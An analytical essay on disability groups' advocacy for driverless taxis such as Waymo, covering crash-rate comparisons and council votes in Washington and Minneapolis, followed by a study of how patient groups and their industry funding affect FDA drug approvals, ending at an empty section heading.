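Federal law forbids rideshare drivers from refusing passengers with guide dogs, but many still do. In *I am blind. Self-driving cars like Waymo give people like me independence*, Claire Stanley (2025), advocacy director of the American Council of the Blind, calls these refusals a weekly, if not daily, indignity for blind people in Washington. On a business trip to the West Coast she hailed a Waymo and for once felt like an ordinary passenger, without a "special request". She wants the city to let Waymo operate without a human in the car, because human drivers refuse to take her.

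Her other options are slow. NOTUS's *D.C.'s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?* describes the city's paratransit, a service for disabled people who cannot easily use buses and trains. Riders must book at least a day ahead, and a 20-minute trip can take an hour because the vehicle often stops for other passengers. The American Foundation for the Blind's *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026) cites a survey in which 74 per cent of blind and low-vision people thought developing driverless cars was important, compared with 41 per cent of sighted people. Some guide-dog users are so tired of refusals that they expect not to replace their dog when it retires.

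Blind organisations had already pressed this case in California. In July 2023 more than a dozen community groups wrote to the state's Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether robotaxi companies may charge for rides. Axios' *Disability advocates push for robotaxi expansion* reports that they included San Francisco's LightHouse for the Blind, the Epilepsy Foundation of Northern California and Self-Help for the Elderly. They asked the commission to approve Waymo's permit "at the earliest possible opportunity". The city's transport agency opposed approval, saying the cars stopped unexpectedly and failed to keep away from a burning building. In August the commission approved permits for Waymo and its rival Cruise, which belonged to General Motors.

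These groups want the cars to be accessible as well as available soon. In research by the American Foundation for the Blind, only 49 per cent of blind people who had used a driverless car found it fully accessible. Many had trouble finding the car or getting out somewhere safe, and one complained of being left "nowhere near my actual destination". A blind passenger dropped off a block early may not know which way to walk. The foundation therefore asked Washington to allow the cars and, at the same time, set rules for the app, the controls inside the car, emergency communication and exits. It also wanted companies to provide a growing number of vehicles that wheelchair users can board. It argued that a council should set these requirements before thousands of cars are on the road, while it still has something the companies want.

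### Cars that wheelchair users cannot board

A rider cannot board a standard Waymo in a wheelchair. When the council held a hearing on driverless taxis in July 2026, the bill before it did not require companies to offer any wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Kelly Mack, who uses a wheelchair-accessible rideshare service when she can, told NOTUS that most of those rides get canceled. She and her husband once went to the airport a day before an early flight because paratransit could not promise them a vehicle in time. She asked the council to require accessibility by law, since otherwise disabled people would have to sue for it.

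Matthew Walsh, a Waymo spokesman, replied that the company does not build vehicles and had not found an electric one that was both fully wheelchair-accessible and suited to its equipment. Jonathan Rogers, who heads the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles, was unimpressed. Washington requires taxi companies to make 20 per cent of their fleets accessible, although these small businesses do not build cars either and do not own most of the ones they use. Taxis provide about 96 per cent of the city's wheelchair-accessible rides, more than 166,000 of them in 2025. The city let Uber and Lyft begin operating more than a decade ago without such a rule, which Rogers called a "big flaw".

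The taxi figures also suggest that wheelchair users could end up worse off. If robotaxis draw away the passengers who keep taxis in business, accessible taxis may disappear too. Kelsey Maurine Brickl, a wheelchair user in Nevada, makes a similar argument about public transport. In *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims*, Fitzgerald (2026) reports that Brickl petitioned the state in August to halt Waymo's launch, days after regulators had allowed the company 1,000 cars in the Las Vegas area. Nevada law requires driverless taxi companies to supply an accessible vehicle on request. Most do so by hiring a company with human drivers. Waymo did not yet have such a contract there, but said it would comply with the law. The Nevada Transportation Authority said it did not have to answer the petition, although state law allows 15 days to ask for a reversal and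 Brickl had filed within six.

Brickl fears that robotaxis will take fares from buses and trains, which wheelchair users can board, and leave transit agencies less able to serve them. Fitzgerald supports this with a finding that about half of taxi trips replace more sustainable ways of travelling. The underlying research is about Uber and Lyft, so it is a reasonable guide to the effects of robotaxis but does not measure them.

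Disabled people also encounter self-driving cars as pedestrians. When Portland, Oregon, welcomed Waymo, Disability Rights Oregon's *Statement on Waymo Driverless Cars in Portland* called the news exciting, provided the city council held the company to its promises. It also demanded that the cars reliably recognise wheelchair users in crosswalks. A wheelchair user who cannot ride in the cars still has to cross the road in front of them, so she bears the third-party risk without the benefit.

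The two groups mostly share a goal but differ on what should come first. No car on the market meets both Waymo's specifications and a wheelchair user's needs, so if a council required accessible driverless cars from the first day, blind riders would have to wait until somebody designed one. Without any requirement, companies would have little reason to design one, as Uber and Lyft showed. A city can instead let the cars start on condition that the company sends an accessible van with a human driver to anyone who asks. Waymo already does this with local organisations in some of its cities. Brickl objects that such rides can cost more and take longer to arrive. A city could address this by setting a maximum price and waiting time and penalising companies that exceed them.

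### A 2017 estimate of the cost of waiting

A delay might harm other people as well as blind riders. If driverless cars crash less than human drivers do, keeping them off the road also leads to deaths, mostly of people who never thought of ordering one. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, is the best-known attempt to count these deaths. It compares three rules for releasing driverless cars to the public. Under the first, a regulator allows them once they cause 10 per cent fewer deaths per mile than the average human driver. The others wait until the reduction is 75 or 90 per cent, which many people would call nearly perfect.

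The core of such a model is short. The number of road deaths in a year is

D = M × [s × a + (1 − s) × h]

where M is the total number of miles driven, s is the share driven by driverless cars, and a and h are the death rates per mile of driverless cars and human drivers. Kalra and Groves assumed that s would grow gradually after release and that a would fall as the cars improved. In 2017 nobody knew how fast either would happen, so they ran the model for hundreds of combinations. In the short run, the 10 per cent rule saved more lives than the stricter rules in nearly all of them, and sometimes hundreds of thousands more. In the long run it did better in every combination, by more than half a million lives in some.

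Early self-driving cars prevent few deaths. Suppose that 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and that cars 10 per cent safer than human drivers drive a tenth of the miles. They prevent 400 deaths a year. If the cars later become 90 per cent safer and drive half the miles, they prevent 18,000 a year, and a five-year delay in reaching that stage means 90,000 more deaths. Most of the gain from early release therefore comes from reaching the later stage sooner. Early release brings that stage forward because people take years to adopt a new kind of car and engineers learn from the miles it drives.

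The argument is weaker if engineers can learn as much from cars with a human ready to take over, or if an early disaster turns the public against the technology and slows its spread. Adding up deaths also treats a pedestrian killed by a machine as fully offset by a drunk driver's passenger who survives. A car that was 10 per cent safer overall could even be more dangerous to pedestrians if it protected its passengers well enough, so such a rule might help one group of people and harm another.

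Waymo never really tested the 10 per cent rule, because it spent years driving with humans at the wheel before it removed them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on automated driving systems, cites a 2024 comparison by Kusano and colleagues, which found that Waymo's cars had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the company's first 7.1 million miles without a driver. Waymo now reports 82 per cent fewer over a far larger distance. The two comparisons cover different cities, but they suggest that Waymo's cars were much safer than the average driver almost as soon as they drove alone, and that their safety has not changed much since.

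### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the most detailed figures, and its own staff do the analysis. Its data hub covers 220.6 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of March 2026. Of these, 80.6 million were in Phoenix, 67.1 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 51.8 million in Los Angeles, 15.8 million in Austin and 5.4 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas. It takes the human crash rates from police records and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

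The expected number in the table is how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company's charts show 95 per cent confidence intervals. The intervals below are approximate. They come from a Poisson calculation on the crash counts, the usual method for rare events, and treat the human rate as exactly known.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
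|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 50 | 3 | 94% | 83–99% |
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Pedestrian injured | 81 | 6 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 56 | 9 | 84% | 70–93% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 38 | 6 | 84% | 66–94% |

The lower half of the table matters most for third-party risk. A pedestrian who hasn't ordered a robotaxi is safer in front of a Waymo than in front of the average driver, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

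The human rate is the least certain part of the comparison. Drivers don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo raises the rate on the assumption that 32 per cent go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73 per cent instead of 82. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow.

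Waymo's record is still too short to draw any conclusions about deaths alone. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused two or three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have covered. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because catastrophic crashes are rare and the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

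The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. The institute's president said that "on a limited scale" the cars were safer than human drivers, and criticised the federal system that collects the data. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that injury crashes were 81 per cent lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The reduction in reportable crashes ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin the cars had a slightly higher rate than human drivers, though on a small sample.

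San Francisco is also where Waymo reports one of its largest reductions in injury crashes, 90 per cent. Both results can be true because they count different things. Waymo's cars may have many minor collisions in dense traffic but few that hurt anyone. Other drivers cause some of these collisions. IIHS found that a Waymo was 91 per cent less likely than a human driver to run into the vehicle in front, but only 40 per cent less likely to be struck from behind.

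A third comparison, by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, used insurance claims by other people against the car's operator. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for human drivers in general, and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking. So only a little of Waymo's advantage comes from its newer vehicles.

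Waymo updated its figures in September 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, gives the distance as 271 million miles. That headline refers to 841 injuries, but Waymo's figure is for crashes, and one crash can injure several people.

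The results apply only to Waymo. A rival with different sensors, software or testing could be far more dangerous, and a regulator who based a rule for all driverless cars on Waymo's record would be trusting companies that had not shown their own cars to be safe.

### Blocked fire engines and suspended services

San Francisco's transport agency told Axios it had counted 261 incidents involving Cruise and 85 involving Waymo in the year to April 2023, from unexpected stops to collisions. These counts don't account for mileage, so they don't show which company was worse. A week after the state approved both permits, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet. That October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying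 to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

The groups who wrote to the commission in 2023 had asked it to approve Waymo, not Cruise, and their choice looks sound. One part of the system also worked, since California could withdraw a permit within weeks of an accident, while the FDA often takes years to withdraw a drug whose confirmatory trial has failed. A regulator can recall a car fleet quickly because it knows where every car is and because passengers who lose the service can still call a human driver.

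Waymo's cars have repeatedly obstructed emergency crews, and Trevellyan (2026), in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, reports that driverless taxis had made headlines for this in recent months. The council asked for more safeguards in September, but California leaves robotaxi permits to state agencies, and a month later Waymo opened its San Diego service to everyone. In December 2025, a power cut had switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

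None of this appears in Waymo's table, because a robotaxi that holds up an ambulance for four minutes has not crashed, even if the patient dies. Human drivers block ambulances too, but police do not file crash reports about it, so nobody can compare the two rates the way they can compare injury rates. A city could ask its fire and ambulance crews to record each delay, whether a human or a machine caused it.

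A fault in Waymo's software is also in every Waymo, whereas a tired driver endangers only the people around one car. MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026) links to a report that the company had recalled its entire US fleet because a fault let cars drive at speed through freeway work zones. The average crash rate can therefore stay low for years and still be a poor guide to how bad the worst day could be. However, once Waymo finds a fault, it can correct it in every car, which nobody can do with human drivers.

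### The vote in Washington, D.C.

Washington, D.C., allows companies to test driverless cars only with a human operator inside. In late 2025 the council's transport committee was still waiting for a safety study from the city's transport department. Axios' *Why D.C. hasn't greenlit Waymo and other robotaxis* (2025) reports that the department had promised the study for that autumn and then postponed it to the new year. The committee's chairman, Charles Allen, would not move a bill without it.

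Allen introduced his bill in 2026 and held a hearing on 13 July that lasted about ten hours. Fischer and Reinstein (2026), in *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*, write that support came mostly from the industry, business groups and community groups, and opposition from unions, rideshare drivers and some advocacy organisations. Opponents raised concerns about safety and the jobs of about 35,000 gig workers. The keenest potential passengers, the city's residents with a vision disability, number about 17,000, or about half as many as the gig workers.

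They were also better organised. Workers from three unions testified, according to Velazquez (2026), a reporter for the news site Prism. Bill Davis, who leads a Teamsters branch that represents UPS drivers, called the bill "very broad" and said his members opposed it. This is what one would expect from Olson's account of unions. The branch of the transit workers' union had endorsed Janeese Lewis George, a council member running for mayor, in December 2025. City Journal, a conservative magazine, argues that her safety warnings were therefore insincere, but a politician can sincerely agree with her supporters. The magazine also carelessly cites a 96 per cent reduction in injury crashes. That number matches Waymo's figure for collisions between vehicles at intersections, not its figure for all injury crashes.

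Waymo was lobbying hard on the other side. In Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* (2026), Walsh objected to the limit of 200 cars for each company but supported the idea of paying to retrain drivers. The reporter guessed that the unions were holding out for a better deal. Allen's revised bill, dated 9 November, offered them one. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, compares the two versions:

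| | Original bill | Revised bill |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet limit | 200 cars per company, which the transport department could raise | 200 per company and 800 in the city, which only a new law could raise |
| Fees | $1 million to apply and $5 million for a permit | $15,000 to apply and $750 per car |
| Charge per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Workers | Some of the revenue for drivers who lose work | Retraining money, and a right for rideshare drivers to bargain collectively |
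| Wheelchair users | No requirement for accessible cars | Companies must start adding accessible driverless cars by 2032, or sooner if one enters service elsewhere, and reach 20% of the fleet by 2034 |

The companies got lower fees, the drivers got a bargaining right that federal law generally denies to independent contractors, and wheelchair users got a deadline. Blind riders, who wanted the service soon, got the least. Companies would still have had to drive 75,000 miles in the city without a human before they could apply to carry passengers, and Rogers thought paid rides unlikely before 2028. He gave that timetable in reply to public comments about the speed of the legislation.

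Bash (2026), in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*, reports that the committee killed the bill with a tie vote on 12 November, two days after Allen published the new version.

The crash data alone cannot have decided the vote. IIHS had published its results ten days after the hearing, and they gave members who were worried about safety a strong reason to vote yes. A member could still reasonably have doubted whether results from Phoenix would hold in a city with snow, but the revised bill reduced much of that doubt by keeping the experiment small, with a limit of 800 cars that regulators could stop at once. The fleet limit and the money for retraining did less to reassure drivers who expected the limit to rise one day. Most likely, enough members gave more weight to lost jobs, or to the unions that spoke about them, than to a benefit at least a year away.

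The city could have had roughly 90 fewer injury crashes a year, assuming 800 cars each drove 100 miles a day (29 million miles a year in total) and the average difference between Waymo and human drivers held. The real number would be lower, because some passengers would otherwise have taken the Metro and the city would not have had 800 cars at the start. As with a refused drug, nobody can identify the people who would have been spared injury.

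In December the council moved ahead with a different bill for disabled passengers, covering taxis and companies such as Uber and Lyft. The American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD, 2026) welcomed the council's first vote and expected the final one on 15 December. Companies would have to let wheelchair users order, track and pay for rides in the same app as everyone else. The city could fine them for long delays and for each accessible trip they failed to complete. A 25-cent charge on every trip in an ordinary vehicle would help pay for accessible ones. The bill would also bar drivers from turning away passengers with service animals, the problem that made Stanley want a car without a driver.

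This bill fits Wilson's client politics much better than the robotaxi bill did. Disabled passengers gain a lot, while each other passenger pays a quarter, which is too little to organise against. No large group of workers risks losing its jobs. For blind riders, the bill is still a weaker remedy than a driverless car, because drivers keep refusing them even though federal law already bans it. It will help them only if the city enforces it. It also would not reduce crashes.

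### Human monitors in Minneapolis

Minneapolis considered an ordinance that would deny what Stanley was asking for by requiring every driverless taxi to carry a human safety monitor with a driving licence, paid at least the minimum wage. Minnesota legislators had agreed that the state needed rules for driverless cars but not on what they should be, according to MPR News, so the city acted alone. On 29 September 2026 the council, sitting as a committee, backed the ordinance by seven votes to four, with two members absent, and sent it to a final vote two days later.

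Council member Robin Wonsley defended the ordinance by citing the jobs that automation destroys. That is a more candid argument than safety, because a monitor adds little safety to a car that already has 82 per cent fewer injury crashes. The requirement does much more for employment, since the company has to pay a person for every hour the car is on the road, as a taxi firm does. Mayor Jacob Frey's spokesperson called the ordinance "a back door ban" and said it would tempt the state to overrule the city. Waymo, which was still testing in the area with humans at the wheel, said the rule would limit its ability to operate.

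A monitor on board could help disabled passengers by lowering a ramp, securing a wheelchair, or telling a blind passenger that the car had stopped on the wrong side of the road. But the ordinance was written to protect drivers' jobs, and a monitor who dislikes dogs could cause trouble for passengers with guide dogs, a problem that driverless cars remove. A rule meant to help passengers would require this assistance and let the company decide whether a person or a machine provides it.

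Jobs were the main argument for restriction in both cities, but it also mattered which side had to win a vote. Washington's law already banned robotaxis without an operator, so opponents only had to stop a bill, and a tie was enough. Minnesota had no such ban, so opponents in Minneapolis had to pass one. The mayor might veto it, and they needed nine votes to override him. They had seven in committee, so they could reach nine only if both absent members joined them. In Nevada and California, state agencies made the decision and allowed the cars on the road despite objections from a city council or a wheelchair user. Disabled people had much the same needs in all these places.

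## Whom the advocates speak for and whether regulators follow them

Disabled people made much the same case for driverless cars in Washington and in California and got opposite answers, so a few local decisions cannot show how much organised groups sway regulators. Drug approvals are better evidence because the FDA has ruled on hundreds of new drugs, for diseases whose patients range from very well organised to hardly organised.

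### Carpenter's study of approval times

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter compared these drugs in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002). *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, by Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), summarises it and 14 other studies. Carpenter treats each review as a monthly choice between approving the drug and studying it further. Further study may reveal a danger, and approving a bad drug does lasting damage to the agency's reputation, which a recall cannot repair. But patients and reporters complain about the wait, and they complain more when a disease gets a lot of attention. The FDA approves the drug once another month of complaints would hurt the agency more than another month of study would help it. On this theory, the FDA will approve a drug for a famous disease sooner than an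 equally good drug for an obscure one.

Carpenter compared the FDA's drug review times between 1977 and 2000 with the wealth and number of each disease's patient groups, its media coverage and the attention Congress paid to it. Reviews were shorter for diseases with richer groups and heavier coverage. Patient groups could have less influence when there were many small ones, probably because they found it hard to coordinate, and elected politicians mattered less than the press. In Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002), he gave the example of asthma, which caused more deaths and hospital stays than arthritis but whose drugs waited longer for approval. Arthritis patients tended to be older, richer and more politically active. Because the FDA has a limited number of reviewers, a faster review for an arthritis drug may mean a longer wait for patients with asthma. Carpenter also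 found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster for diseases that put more people in hospital, so it was not responding to publicity alone.

Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, estimated the size of the effect from 766 new drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000. They counted the Washington Post articles, excluding obituaries, that mentioned each disease in the years up to a drug's submission. An extra 289 articles a year was associated with a review 8.7 months shorter, compared with an average of about 25 months for approved drugs. The budget of the richest patient organisation made a difference only for later drugs for a disease, such as the twentieth treatment for high blood pressure. Lobbying by the companies had no consistent effect.

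Few diseases gain 289 articles. In 1995 the Post mentioned the average disease about 70 times and the most heavily covered one 2,948 times, so a handful of diseases, probably including AIDS, may account for much of the result. The researchers counted articles from before the review, so a quick approval cannot have caused the coverage. But a disease in the news may also attract more research money and better trials, which could also speed approval. The researchers tried to allow for how common and how deadly each disease was, but lacked the data for about a third of the drugs.

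These studies also measure only speed, not whether the drugs approved quickly were good ones. Ten of the 15 studies that Forrest and colleagues found mainly measured speed, and eight came from just two research programmes. One study of decisions covered 376 meetings of the FDA's advisory committees, the outside panels that vote on whether to recommend a drug. It found that neither press coverage nor the views of public speakers predicted whether the agency would depart from a panel's advice, though the speakers might have swayed the panel itself. The effect on speed may also have shrunk since 1992, when companies began paying fees towards reviews. The FDA's decisions now cluster just before its deadlines, which leaves patient groups fewer months to cut from a review.

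### Eteplirsen

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects their muscles. The company Sarepta designed eteplirsen to restore some of it in about 13 per cent of patients, or 1,300 to 1,900 Americans. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, a law article, describes the key trial of 12 patients. Eight took the drug and four took a placebo for 24 weeks, then all 12 took the drug. Treated boys seemed to keep more of their ability to walk, but only in a later calculation that left out two of the treated boys. The FDA had already turned down another Duchenne drug after three randomised trials with 290 patients.

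Families campaigned hard for eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. BioSpace's *Sarepta Gets No Love From the FDA's New Drugs Director* counts 52 public speakers, including boys with the disease, and mentions supportive letters from members of Congress and 36 Duchenne experts. The advisory committee voted seven to six against the drug, although BioSpace reports a seven-to-six vote in favour. Ellis Unger, who ran the FDA office reviewing it, was unconvinced. In a larger study then under way, the drug had raised dystrophin by an average of only 0.3 per cent, and he thought patients needed at least 10 per cent, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, rejected that threshold and overruled him. Unger appealed, and the acting chief scientist also thought the data inadequate, but the commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock,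 and the FDA granted accelerated approval in September 2016. Sarepta put the average cost at $300,000 per patient, according to RAPS's *Sarepta Wins Controversial FDA Approval*.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the decision a capitulation to "pressure from politicians and patients". The Lincoln Daily News reported that Califf wrote he had found "no basis" for thinking the patient community had unduly influenced Woodcock. Scientists on the families' side may have persuaded her, including Duchenne specialists who wrote to her from UCLA (2016) that the evidence for dystrophin was strong. Forrest and colleagues add that Woodcock worried a rejection might threaten Sarepta's survival. Families had also hoped for the drug that failed when tested in 290 patients, so their pressure alone was not enough. It probably helped most where senior officials already disagreed.

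The later evidence is still weak. In a trial of 79 boys, dystrophin reached 0.63 per cent after 96 weeks, according to *FDA-approved antisense oligonucleotide therapies for duchenne muscular dystrophy*, a 2026 review. The boys lost walking ability more slowly than untreated boys in other records, but the trial had no suitable comparison group of its own. The approval may also affect patients with other diseases. Ramachandran (2025) told a Senate committee that companies look to the FDA's past decisions to judge how much evidence they will need.

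### Aduhelm

Far more people had a stake in Aduhelm, Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease. It clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large, identical trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. With more data, the company found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. About a third of high-dose patients had swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms.

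In November 2020, ten of the 11 members of the advisory committee voted against relying on the successful trial, and the other was undecided. The Alzheimer's Association, the largest American charity for the disease, urged the FDA to approve the drug anyway, because patients in the early stages could not wait years for another trial. In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval based on the fall in amyloid. Three committee members resigned. A congressional inquiry later found that the FDA had collaborated inappropriately with Biogen, so the company also had influence, perhaps more than the patient groups did.

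The Alzheimer's Association received donations from Biogen but still protested within days when the company priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year. Medicare then refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and few patients took it. Biogen dropped Aduhelm in January 2024 and ended the trial that was supposed to confirm its benefit, so that benefit was never confirmed. Supporters can point out that two similar antibodies have since slowed decline modestly in large trials, but those trials cannot show whether Aduhelm would have done so.

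### Elevidys and RP1

Sarepta also makes Elevidys, the gene therapy that the FDA fully approved despite a failed confirmatory trial. In July 2025, after the two deaths from liver failure, the agency asked the company to stop all shipments. Sarepta at first refused and then agreed. Families waiting for treatment protested, and conservative commentators attacked Vinay Prasad, the official in charge of gene therapies. Ten days after its request, the FDA let shipments resume for boys who could still walk. Prasad left the agency that week and returned in August.

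In November the FDA limited Elevidys to patients who can walk and added its most prominent warning about liver damage. Both boys who died had already lost the ability to walk. Parents of boys who could walk and parents of boys who could not therefore faced different risks, and a single organisation for all Duchenne families cannot easily speak for both.

The FDA's reversal on RP1, the melanoma treatment it had twice rejected, is even harder to attribute to one cause, because any of several might have been enough. Patients and doctors pressed for it, and an outside panel supported it. As Singer noted, two Wall Street Journal editorials also attacked the second rejection as "inexplicable", and the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May.

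People remember these four drugs because officials disagreed over them, so they make pressure seem to work more often than it does. In March 2026 the FDA decided that the results for AMT-130, a treatment for Huntington's disease, were not good enough. Rachel Reising, who carries the Huntington's gene, travelled to Washington to lobby senators, as she describes in the Washington Examiner's *Americans with terminal diseases won’t survive more FDA delays* (2026). By then the maker had announced it would release the treatment in Britain first.

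### Who pays patient organisations

*Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) examined the tax records, annual reports and websites of 104 American groups with revenues of at least $7.5 million. At least 83 per cent took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and 36 per cent had a current industry executive on the board. Only one group stated that it refused industry money. McCoy told a reporter that the patient voice was "speaking with a pharma accent", according to KFF Health News' *Patient Advocacy Groups Rake In Donations From Pharma*.

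A group can take a company's money without depending on it. Of the 59 groups that published the size of their donations, at least 11 received a tenth or more of their revenue from industry and 20 received less. The other 28 reported ranges too broad to tell. A survey in the same year covered much smaller groups, with a median revenue of nearly $300,000. MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding* reports that 12 per cent of the groups with industry money got more than half their income from it, or about one in twelve of all the groups surveyed. Eight per cent of the leaders said they had felt pressure to conform to donors' interests. That figure may understate donors' influence, since a leader who already agrees with a donor would feel no pressure.

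Drug companies' payments to patient groups are concentrated in Poland too. *Pharmaceutical Industry Payments to Patient Organizations in Poland* (Makowska, Mulinari and Ozieranski, 2024) found that 33 companies gave €13.7 million to 273 groups between 2012 and 2020, and that ten groups received 46 per cent of it. A regulator therefore needs to know how much industry money a particular group takes, and whether any of it comes from the company whose product is under review, because knowing that most groups take some is of little use.

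### Who speaks at FDA hearings

FDA advisory committees set aside time for the public to speak. The bioethicist Leah Rand and her colleagues read the records of 161 meetings on drug approvals held between 2015 and 2023, with 1,481 testimonies. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* reports that 82 per cent of the speakers supported approval. Patients and their families gave 48 per cent of the testimonies, and 99 per cent of those with experience of the drug supported approval. Public health advocates from organisations not devoted to one disease were the only group that mostly opposed it, in 72 per cent of their testimonies. Such critics have an awkward task because, as Aaron (2026) points out in *Innovation Politics at the FDA*, others can portray opposition to a drug company as "anti-patient".

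Nearly everyone who has taken an unapproved drug did so in a trial. Patients who gave up on the drug have little reason to travel to a hearing, and those who died in the trial cannot. Suppose a drug helps 30 of 100 patients. If one in five of the patients it helped speaks at the hearing, but only one in fifty of the others, about four in five speakers will be people the drug helped, although it did not help most of those who took it.

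Forty-three per cent of speakers disclosed a conflict of interest, and they were 11 per cent more likely to recommend approval than speakers who disclosed none. In Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025), Rand explained that most of the patients' conflicts were travel costs. Few patients can afford a weekday trip to suburban Maryland, so the drug company flies them in. A plane ticket is unlikely to change a patient's opinion of a drug, but the company can choose whom to fly. Rand's study could not show whether testimony changed any votes. Aaron Kesselheim, who co-wrote it, had his own prior dispute with the FDA, as one of the three committee members who resigned over Aduhelm.

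Committees also have patient and consumer representatives. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent of them, at least one representative was active in a group with drug-company funding, and at 11 per cent the group had money from the maker of the drug under review. On the nervous system drugs committee, the consumer representative was active in an industry-funded group at 89 per cent of meetings. That committee still voted against both eteplirsen and Aduhelm.

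Hearings matter less than they used to. The share of newly approved drugs that went before a committee fell from 59 per cent in 2011 to 6 per cent in 2021, according to Forrest and colleagues, and Rand said in late 2025 that the FDA had since cancelled nearly all the meetings. Without these meetings, advocates can still take their case to officials, senators and newspapers, but opponents have fewer chances to answer them in person.

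### Waymo's Accessibility Network

Many of the disability groups that want Waymo's cars belong to its Waymo Accessibility Network, which started with 13 members and now has 20. The network includes the American Council of the Blind, where Claire Stanley is advocacy director, and two of the groups that asked California to approve Waymo's permit in 2023, LightHouse for the Blind and Self-Help for the Elderly. Members help with user research and test the product. Waymo describes this work without saying whether it pays the groups or their volunteers. Even an unpaid member gets a say in the design of the cars, which it might not want to lose.

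Some groups in the network have still pushed for regulation. The American Foundation for the Blind pressed the D.C. Council for accessibility rules, and the American Association of People with Disabilities, a founding member, backed the city's bill to fine ride companies that fail wheelchair users. United Spinal Association, whose president praised the network at its launch, represents people who still cannot board a standard Waymo in a wheelchair.

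These groups criticise the terms of Waymo's service but generally want the service itself. Kelsey Maurine Brickl, who asked Nevada to halt Waymo's launch, acted on her own. Six of the 20 members serve mainly blind people, who can use the present cars more easily than wheelchair users can. A council that heard only from the network would learn much more about the cars' faults than about whether robotaxis might drain money from accessible taxis and buses.

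### Why the groups take the money

Susannah Rose, who led the survey of smaller patient groups, says in *It's Not Just MDs* that industry money can be crucial to a group's work. A company may be the only sponsor with a reason to care about patients with a rare disease, and a group that sends nobody to Washington leaves its members unheard. This is more serious because Carpenter found that drugs for diseases with rich organisations and heavy press coverage were approved sooner. If regulators ignored every group with industry money, the best-endowed charities would suffer least, and the asthma patients in his example might wait even longer.

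A donation does not make an advocate's claim false either. Stanley says that drivers refuse blind passengers with guide dogs, and a city can check this by sending out testers, whoever funds her organisation. Similarly, the dystrophin measurements for eteplirsen would have been just as low if Sarepta had had no contact with Duchenne families. Funding matters more when an advocate claims to know what patients want, because officials can seldom check that by examining the product. It may matter most when a group stays silent. McCoy and colleagues report a concern that funded groups say nothing about drug prices, on which their members' and donors' interests are directly opposed. The Alzheimer's Association, however, did protest over the price of Aduhelm.

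### Checks a regulator can make

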